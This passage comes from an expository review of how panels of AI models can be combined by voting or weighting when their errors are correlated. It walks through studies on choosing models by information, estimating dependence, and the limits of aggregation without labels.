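A panel can also avoid redundancy by leaving some models out. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, consider a user who can ask only a few models each question. Their method starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the truth. They prove that if the models erred independently, the best panel of a given size would contain the most accurate ones.

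When errors are correlated, a weaker model can be the better addition. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A model that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits. These are the amounts that different second models would add:

| Second model | Information added |
|---|---|
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 0.18 bits |
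| 70% accurate, independent errors | 0.08 bits |
| 80% accurate, error correlation 0.5 | 0.06 bits |
| Exact copy | 0 bits |

Turkmen and colleagues tested the method on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions that they converted into yes-or-no form. They used 80% of the questions to estimate how informative 12 models were and the rest for testing. The best panel had five models and an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In one run, the method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas the first four models chosen by accuracy were all from OpenAI.

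The improvement over a single model was also small. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong 16.9% of the time in that run. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a panel of six models chosen by information was wrong 14.1% of the time, compared with 14.9% for a panel of the six most accurate models.

Penalizing all similarity between answers worked less well. After GPT-5-chat, that approach selected Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-nano, which were only 66% and 67% accurate, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Accurate models agree largely because they are right, so a method that avoids agreement tends to select weak models.

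The researchers also calculated how well an unlimited number of models could do. In their model, each AI model has a hidden score on every question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the models, which gives any two scores a correlation of ρ. With unlimited models of equal accuracy, the error rate of even the best voting rule is:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − accuracy) / √ρ)

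Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. On the medical questions, the average ρ was 0.55. A majority vote of unlimited models that were each 80% accurate would therefore still be wrong about 13% of the time, because on that 13% of questions the common part of the score is low enough that most of the models answer wrongly. The hidden scores are more correlated than the errors, so 0.55 is not comparable with the error correlations in earlier sections.

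### Why some panels gain more than others

The choice of comparison partly explains why these gains may seem to conflict with the finding that standard aggregation closed at most 11% of the gap on Kohli's panel. Kohli compared each method with a simulated panel of independent judges, which on one dataset was 22 points more accurate than the real panel. A 3.5-point gain over majority voting would have closed only 16% of that gap.

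Weights also help only when the judges differ. If all the judges are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, they should all have the same weight, and only the number of yes votes needed to win can be adjusted. Kohli's judges were almost equally accurate. Kuai and colleagues gained much more from accuracy weights, which suggests that their three judges were less alike.

The standard methods on Kohli's panel assumed independent errors, unlike the Ising method. The one method Kohli tried that used correlations helped on one dataset and hurt on another. The Ising results are therefore the best evidence that modelling dependence can improve a vote substantially, but they come from one study of three yes-or-no tasks. The gains from choosing models by information were less than a point on both sets of questions, which is closer to Kohli's finding than to the Ising results.

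### Noisy and changing estimates

Estimating dependence takes many questions, especially when the models are accurate. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 of 200 questions. If their errors were independent, they would share 0.5 mistakes on average. Each additional shared mistake raises the estimated error correlation by about 0.1, as much as the average difference between related and unrelated models in the study by Gorbett and colleagues. A hundred models would form 4,950 pairs, so some pairs would look closely related by chance.

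Weights based on correlations can magnify these errors. Suppose two models estimate the same quantity, and the second model's typical error is 20% larger than the first's. These are the weights that minimize the error of their weighted average:

| Error correlation | Weight of the first model | Weight of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 129% | −29% |

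Overestimating the correlation by 0.1 can therefore turn a small positive weight into a negative one, so a vote from the second model counts against the answer it chose. This may be why Kohli's correlation-based weights were unstable. Requiring the weights to be positive, or moving every estimated correlation towards the average, would reduce the problem but also weaken the discount.

Adding more models can also make the estimates worse. The best voting rule that Turkmen and colleagues used looks up how often yes was the correct answer for each pattern of votes. Five models can produce 32 patterns, but 13 can produce 8,192, and MMLU provided only 8,000 questions for the estimates. Many patterns were rare or missing, and with all 13 models the error rate rose to 17.1%, worse than the 15.0% for GPT-4.1 alone in one run.

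The questions must also resemble those the panel will face later. On the Ising poster, the average coupling between judges from different companies was 0.38 for relevance, 0.30 for toxicity and 0.11 for summaries. The DeepSeek pair had a coupling of 0.10 on summaries, slightly below the average across companies, although the poster describes couplings within companies as consistently higher. Weights fitted to one task may therefore discount the wrong judges on another. A new version of a model can also make different mistakes from the old one, so its weight needs rechecking.

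### Mistakes that no weighting can find

A weighted vote can only choose among the answers it receives. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the questions in the main dataset, so no choice of weights could have raised accuracy above 94.9%. On a yes-or-no question, a rule with unequal couplings could in principle reject a unanimous answer, but only if it had learned that unanimous answers to such questions tend to be wrong.

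Even when some model is right, the votes may not show which one. At least one model was right on nearly every Colombian law question, but Manrique and colleagues state that no rule could recover the correct answers without labels. Their evidence is that a majority vote failed, but that doesn't rule out better methods. A better method would still need some reason to prefer the minority's answer.

Fitting a method without labels adds another problem. The Ising model sorts questions into the two groups that best explain the votes, but the votes don't establish that these are the questions whose correct answers are yes and no. Swapping the groups' names fits the votes equally well, so the method must assume that most judges are usually right. If most judges share a false belief, the method can treat the few who disagree as mistaken.

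Gorbett and colleagues worked out how much anyone can prove about shared errors without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten, they also both accept the true claim, which proves that they share an error. In the other four, they both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and, without labels, can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth.

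If the models also agree on the true claim alone in 80 other pairs, an observer without labels sees six contradictions and 84 consistent agreements. The rate of shared error could then be anywhere from 6% to 90%, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that the votes alone can't narrow that range. In their tests on written answers, after they corrected for a bias towards answering yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. The check works worst on models that answer opposite claims consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong together.
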